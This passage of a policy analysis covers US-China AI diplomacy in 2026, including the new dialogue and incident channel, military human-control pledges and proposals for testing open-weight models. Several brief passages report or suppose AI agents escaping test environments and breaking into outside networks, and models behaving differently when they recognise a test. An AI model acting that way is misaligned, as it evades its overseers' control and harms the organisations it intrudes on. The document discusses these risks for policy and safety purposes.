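China's foreign ministry replied on 19 August that countries have the right to choose their own partners and AI models (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*). Its spokesman Lin Jian said China opposed "forcing countries to take sides" and wanted respect for every country's digital sovereignty.

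This extends the equal-rights claim of 2023, which covered developing and using AI, to choosing a supplier. It also protects the customers of Chinese companies from American pressure. The principle is hard to fault, but it leaves the United States free to withhold its own technology from WAICO members.

### Beijing's answer to the call for a slowdown

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Amodei's proposals included coordination among leading developers and more international cooperation.

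Guo answered two days later that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and he called for "open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" for limiting China, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

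On 15 September a reporter asked Guo about the slowdown again, and about how China assessed the risks of AI. He answered more fully this time, saying that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI from getting out of control, and he cited the new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published the day before. He added that no country or company could develop effective solutions alone, and that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

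Beijing therefore rejected the proposal without claiming that AI was safe. It mainly objected to a few American executives setting the pace for everyone, which they have no authority to do if every country has an equal right to develop AI. ANI reports that at the BRICS summit in New Delhi that month, Xi had called for a global framework based on consensus. Under such a framework, China could block any slowdown it disliked.

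But the equal-rights claim is compatible with some slowdowns. If only the leading companies slowed down, other countries could catch up, which would make countries more equal. Amodei's plan would have made catching up harder for China because it included tighter export controls. Guo did not say in either reply what kind of slowdown China would accept.

Trump opposed a slowdown as well, because he wanted to stay ahead of China. Before Xi arrived in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his name for AI, "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He was partly right, since neither government wanted American companies to set a slower pace, but Guo had just called for stronger safeguards.

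### New York, 20 September

The two governments first discussed the details of an AI arrangement at trade talks in New York on 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, reporting that the two teams discussed it.

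The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

China's Commerce Ministry later called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks of 2024 were earlier but belonged to a separate process.

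Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks. Finance and trade officials led the New York talks, which were the eighth round of a process that had already produced agreements. They were better placed to win their presidents' approval but probably knew less about testing a model for hacking skill. Using trade negotiators also creates a risk that one side will offer a safety measure in return for lower tariffs and withdraw it in the next trade dispute. There is no public sign that this happened in New York.

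### The Washington summit and the two names

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then published nearly identical sentences about AI, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
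| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Direct line | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The match suggests that negotiators agreed on one text and let each government use its own name for the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term.

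China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). It did not say that it had adopted the US term, and the Chinese announcement called the technology AI throughout. The White House therefore seems to have overstated the agreement.

The name could matter in practice because many researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any person, while Trump uses it for AI in general. An official who read the word in the researchers' sense might conclude that an attack using a small, cheap model was not an "SI incident". The Chinese name makes that conclusion harder to justify.

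Washington's wording also moved closer to Beijing's in another way. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing visit based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". The September fact sheet added "respect", which Chinese leaders have long asked for. The addition requires nothing of Washington, but it suits a government that wants others to treat it as an equal.

The two sides disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". On 28 September Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Washington wants a bilateral arrangement,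 while Beijing presents it as part of a wider system of global governance. They can put off resolving this disagreement as long as they only exchange views.

### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the year's talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. In November Bessent said that either government could use it to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models.

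The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

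An AI agent belonging to an American company could escape from a test and break into a hospital's network in Shanghai. Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to American servers and suspect a spy agency. Washington could use the company's records of what its agent did to explain the accident within hours, but Beijing would still have to believe it. Something similar has happened to Australia, an American ally. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June, one of its models entered non-public parts of a government health statistics service there.

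The channel would work less well for an open model. If a gang in a third country used a downloaded copy of Kimi to attack an American power company, Moonshot would receive no traffic from that copy, so Beijing would probably learn about the attack from Washington. Beijing could help find the gang, but it could not warn anyone beforehand or switch the model off. It is also unclear whether a copy on somebody else's server would count as one of China's models.

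A channel with vague rules is still better than none. In *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), analysts said that the summit had produced no major breakthrough, but that its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which may matter more if an AI incident looks like an act of war.

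### Bessent's speech of 10 November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what he expected from the next meeting. The two sides would exchange methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, but warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

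China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these subjects, so they may have been American hopes more than an agreed agenda. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Test methods might qualify, since a laboratory can explain how it tests a model for hacking skill without handing over the model.

Testing before release is most important for open models, but the US government's voluntary tests have excluded them since August. American officials would therefore be recommending a practice to China that their own government does not apply to open models such as Amazon's Ergo.

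### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued its new rule on AI chips in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). When he met Trump, Xi seems to have referred to the restrictions only indirectly.

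According to the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports plans for an action plan on the wider relationship, but describes no specific AI safety measure.

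Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches.

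The contrast between Trump and Xi was smaller by the time Trump got home. After the summit he told a Fox News reporter that they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and on 20 November he announced that they had agreed to "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (The Epoch Times, 2026). Accepting a few rules with one rival is consistent with opposing worldwide rules. Trump did not publish any guardrails, however, and the Chinese account mentions none. China's foreign ministry did record him calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

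### Humans and military decisions

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

On its face, the Shenzhen understanding goes well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the Lima statement, but according to VOA, no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks includes the understanding. Xi's public remark about human control is consistent with it but does not refer to the military.

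Bessent's first sentence also covers every military decision, while his second covers only "major" actions. Under the first, a drone could not choose a target without a person's involvement, but under the second it perhaps could, if a single strike did not count as major. "Involved" is vague too, since it could mean that an officer studies the evidence or merely that he presses a button.

Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the looser reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. On 30 September, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Liao fears that commanders under pressure will rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump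 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

### Bessent on "dangerous" Chinese models

In the same interview, CNBC asked Bessent how Washington could work with China on military AI while trying to win the AI race. He said the two were very different matters, and that the United States had to stay ahead because foreign models were multiplying and were "predominantly Chinese". Frudd quotes him as saying that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models "and they are dangerous".

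This is not true of all attacks. In the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and in 2025 Chinese state-backed hackers used Anthropic's closed Claude Code. A narrower claim would have had good support, because the FBI had reported a week earlier that Chinese models were the most common in the attack systems it knew about.

Bessent wanted American laboratories to meet the danger by staying at the frontier and providing the best defence. He did not propose that China limit what its companies publish, even though he had just returned from a meeting where Trump could have asked for such limits. His position had changed considerably since May, when he wanted a protocol with China to keep models from non-state actors.

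### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held the session promised for November. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Neither government appears to have reported a separate session by the end of the month, and no list of delegates is public.

The presidents' meeting may have been the promised exchange. The Korea Times had interpreted the September announcement that way, and Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He and Secretary of State Marco Rubio were among the Americans present. But a summit that also covered trade, drugs and Taiwan could hardly have allowed the detailed discussion of testing that Bessent had promised.

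Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December in Miami, where the United States is hosting the G20 summit. A trade truce that expires on 10 January will probably take up much of their time. China has also threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither side seems to have announced an AI agenda for Miami. Since Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, any AI agreement is more likely to come from the two presidents than from the full summit.

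### Where open models came in

American and Chinese officials discussed issues close to open models several times in 2026, but neither government mentioned open models in its published accounts of the talks quoted here.

| Occasion | Open models | Reason for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May | Implied | Bessent wanted to keep models from non-state actors; the report of an agenda item on open-source tools is unconfirmed |
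| Replies to the slowdown call, September | Implied | China called for "open and inclusive" development, which can include open release |
| New York talks | Absent | The accounts mention only AI issues and alerts |
| Washington summit | Absent from the agreement | Bessent's suggested topics included the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors |
| Bessent's speech, November | Implied | Testing before release would matter most for open models |
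| Shenzhen summit | Absent from the Chinese account | Bessent's later remark about Chinese models covers many open ones |

In the same period, China raised open source outside these talks, proposing an AI open-source community for the BRICS countries. Its diplomats had no reason to raise the subject with Washington, because they were not asking the United States to publish anything and did not want to invite a request for limits.

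Washington's silence is harder to explain, since American officials worried about the same groups that open release helps. One likely reason is that the administration had not agreed on a position to put to China. It promotes American open models, and in the summer it had backed away from restricting Chinese ones after much of the industry objected. Asking Beijing to limit open release would also have raised the question of what Amazon and Nvidia would have to do in return.

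There is no public evidence that Washington made a proposal on open models in 2026, so China's support for open release and equal rights does not appear to have blocked one. The equal-rights claim did affect the wider argument, especially China's refusal to let American companies set the pace. The two governments still agreed on a dialogue and an alert channel, which do not require either country to change what its companies may publish.

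## What an agreement on open models could contain

Neither government has publicly proposed an agreement on open models, so ideas for one come mostly from researchers and former officials. In June 2026 Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that open weights are an unusually promising subject for the two countries, because each can test the other's published models without trusting it.

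Both governments already look for dangers in open models. Loke and Casper note that the Cyberspace Administration of China has urged open developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and that a think tank linked to the Chinese government tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper propose starting with a working group of technical and policy experts from both countries, advised by developers.

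People who favour talks disagree about how far the talks should go. MacCarthy and Schonander want the US and China only to exchange practices, and would postpone restrictions on releases until there is some trust between them. They contrast this with the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would somewhat constrain AI development in both countries.

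Scientists have gone further in unofficial meetings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023. In Beijing in 2024, the researchers called for a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University signed IDAIS statements on red lines, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Several companies' models have arguably crossed the cyberattack line since the Beijing meeting, so an agreement would need to define that line more exactly.

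### Warnings about a published model

The easiest measure would be for each government to warn the other about a dangerous model already online. A warning would name the model, describe what it can do and include enough evidence for the other side to act. The governments could send it through the new incident channel if they count a dangerous release as an incident.

The government receiving a warning could check it by downloading the model and testing it, but could not easily detect that a warning had been withheld. If Beijing knew that a Chinese model could hack into power companies and did not tell Washington, Washington might learn this only from the attacks, and could not prove what Beijing had known.

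A warning also reveals information about its sender. If Washington reports that hackers used Kimi against an American utility, it shows that it detected the attack, and perhaps how. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests beginning with "selective sharing", which could include discussions based on public information, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). That would reduce the risk of disclosure, but the first warnings might contain little new information.

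In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) points out that incident notices work only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments' next topic to be what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

### Shared test methods

The two sides would share test methods by exchanging instructions for testing a model, without exchanging the models themselves. Singer, who compares such tests to crash tests for cars, says that both countries' methods are still new and mostly unstandardised. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested discussing how to build test environments that a model can't escape, and how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

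Open weights make this measure easy to check. If American testers score Kimi at 60% on a hacking test and a Shanghai laboratory scores it at 40%, they can compare methods to find out why; for example, one team may have allowed more attempts. They cannot do this with Claude Mythos. Anthropic's Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to that model, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and the Asia Society warns that Washington can easily read such requests as pressure for sensitive technology. Working on published models avoids this dispute because neither side has to request access.

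The main fear is that the other side could learn from a test how to build the ability it measures. A good test draws out a model's best performance, so instructions for testing hacking skill are partly instructions for hacking. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint work on evaluations can transfer sensitive knowledge in this way. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would accept some of this risk. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, although the effects of real techniques can rarely be measured so precisely.

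The United States and China may be able to share a safeguard without sharing the classified tests behind it. The US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models under Top Secret conditions since 2024, and together they developed a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. Other American developers can learn how the filter works without seeing the tests, and perhaps Chinese developers could too.

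Some Americans value the talks partly as a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, as saying that without dialogue Washington would lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Chinese officials who read that would have good reason to share less at the next meeting.

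### Tests before release

An agreement on thresholds would make voluntary testing mandatory. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in 2024, builds on the IDAIS red lines and proposes "early-warning thresholds", much like the yellow lines in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework. A developer whose model reached such a threshold would have to give its own government much stronger evidence that the model would not cross a red line.

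Under this system, the two governments would exchange the definition of the threshold and, for each model above it, a statement that the developer had done the tests. Neither country would give the other an unreleased model.

Outsiders could then check that statement. Before release, the developer would compute cryptographic hashes of the weights and of its test report, and its government would send both hashes to the other side. The hashes would reveal nothing useful about either file. On release day the developer would publish the report with the weights. Anyone could then confirm that the files matched the hashes and repeat the tests, so a developer that had lied in its report would risk exposure within weeks.

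Agreeing on the threshold could be harder than checking the tests. A government that specifies what level of hacking skill is dangerous may reveal what its own hackers can do. According to the Asia Society, this is why the American cyber threshold is classified. The think tank also finds that neither country has an agency with both the expertise to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. It expects the wider process to take at least a year or two.

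Both countries would have to change their practices. The American testing framework leaves out open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In China, only five of the ten leading developers had reported safety results with any release over the previous year, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes enforcing the tests through the sites where people download models. Independent auditors would certify both open and closed models against standards for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Hugging Face and American cloud companies could then host a foreign open model only if it had passed. Criminals would find uncertified copies elsewhere, but a developer that wanted business customers would have a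 strong reason to comply.

### Withholding models above a threshold

The most difficult measure is a promise not to publish any model above an agreed level of danger. Anyone can check open weights for a breach without access to a laboratory, but this is much less helpful here because they can do so only after release, when nobody can recall the weights.

Until a model is released, outsiders have nothing to test and can't tell whether it is below the line. A rule on withholding models therefore needs evidence from before publication, which could come from independent evaluators inside the laboratory. The developer could also load the weights onto a sealed computer in a third country, where testers from both sides could run tests on the model but not copy it. Employees could also report violations, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how to protect these whistleblowers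 from their own governments.

Each of these would show a rival something valuable. An American evaluator in a Chinese laboratory might learn which chips had trained the model, including any that American rules forbid the company to have. A Chinese evaluator in San Francisco might pick up training methods that took years to develop. Even with the sealed computer, both sides would have to trust the machine, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that a rival could hide a backdoor in a jointly built system to fake compliance.

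*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. A rule about publishing models is easier to police than a rule about secret training, because nobody can offer a model to the whole world in secret. However, a government could evade the publishing rule by letting the weights leak and blaming hackers.

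### One model under each measure

Suppose Qinghe, a fictional company in Hangzhou, finishes a model on 1 March that matches the best closed American system at finding and exploiting software flaws. It plans to publish the weights on 1 April.

| Measure in force | Before 1 April | From 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| None | Qinghe registers the model with Beijing, and Washington hears nothing | Hospitals and criminals get the model on the same day |
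| Warnings | No change | Beijing tells Washington at once what the model can do |
| Shared test methods | Qinghe can run a better test if it wants to | Both governments run the same test and compare results |
| Tests above a threshold | Qinghe must test the model, including a version fine-tuned for attacks | Outsiders check the report against the published files |
| Withholding | Evaluators confirm that the model is above the line | Qinghe offers only a filtered, hosted version |

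If software makers need two months to confirm and fix the flaws the model can find, a warning on 1 April leaves their customers exposed until June. The duty to test would reveal the danger in March. Qinghe could then choose to postpone the release or remove some of the model's hacking skill, but only the last measure would guarantee a delay.

The delay would be worth less if the American company had finished its closed system the previous autumn and spent the winter helping others fix flaws, and much more if that system were only a few weeks old. A sensible rule would therefore set a date for reviewing each decision to withhold a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) similarly recommends revisiting release decisions whenever controls, rival releases or the cost of running models change.

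If Qinghe were an American company, the US government would have less power over the release than the Chinese government has now. No US rule would require Qinghe to register, and it might challenge a ban on publishing weights as a restriction on free speech. The Chinese government would probably learn about the model only after its release, by downloading it.

### Other countries' consent

If the United States and China agreed to withhold dangerous open models, they could restrict countries that never agreed to the rule without removing the danger. The rule would not bind a company in Paris, which could publish a model as dangerous as those withheld, but it would keep a bank in Nairobi from downloading Qinghe's model.

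Warnings fit easily with China's equal-rights claim if they also reach countries other than the US and China. The two governments could copy them to every country's computer emergency team at almost no cost. Publishing the test methods and training people to use them would provide some of the capacity-building that many developing countries have requested. Third countries can also host this work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out of a scientific exchange in May whose listed participants included people from Fudan University and Huawei.

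A testing threshold could count as an "equal rule" if it were public and applied to every developer. A classified threshold would not qualify, because a Brazilian company, for example, could not know whether its models exceeded it.

Withholding a model from open release is much harder to reconcile with the claim of equal rights to AI. The two governments could invite other countries with capable developers, such as France, to help write the rule, which would also close part of the gap. Countries without such developers could receive early software fixes, cheap hosted access and a date for reviewing the decision to withhold. But after the June suspension of Anthropic's models, few would trust hosted access unless the agreement limited each government's power to cut it off.

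China would probably want something in return for withholding models, since its companies publish more of their best models than American ones do. The obvious offer is chips, but Sheehan rejects that bargain because he thinks safety work done as a half-hearted concession won't succeed. He is probably right about testing, which depends on skill and effort. Sincerity matters less for withholding, because a company either publishes a model or doesn't. But China could easily abandon a promise to withhold models once it had the chips, so Washington would have to supply them in stages.

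### The case for no agreement

Some people would rather compete than agree on limits. Jason Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that the United States and its allies should respond to Chinese models by building and deploying open models at scale. He also thinks China's open release of models was always going to be temporary. If he is right, the United States might make concessions to get limits on open release that China would have adopted anyway.

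Others doubt that restraint would be mutual. In September Bessent said of a pause in AI development, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2026). The center still wants the US government to try talking to China's about the pace of development. An agreement could also protect the companies that sell closed models and deny defenders a tool they need.

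These are strong objections to withholding models, especially while neither side can check the other's unreleased ones. They are much weaker objections to warnings and shared tests, which would not stop anyone from publishing. Hsu's alternative has its own weakness, because more American open models would not make a dangerous model any safer to publish.

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He suggested standards, principles and guidelines instead, which could include common test methods and perhaps a voluntary threshold.
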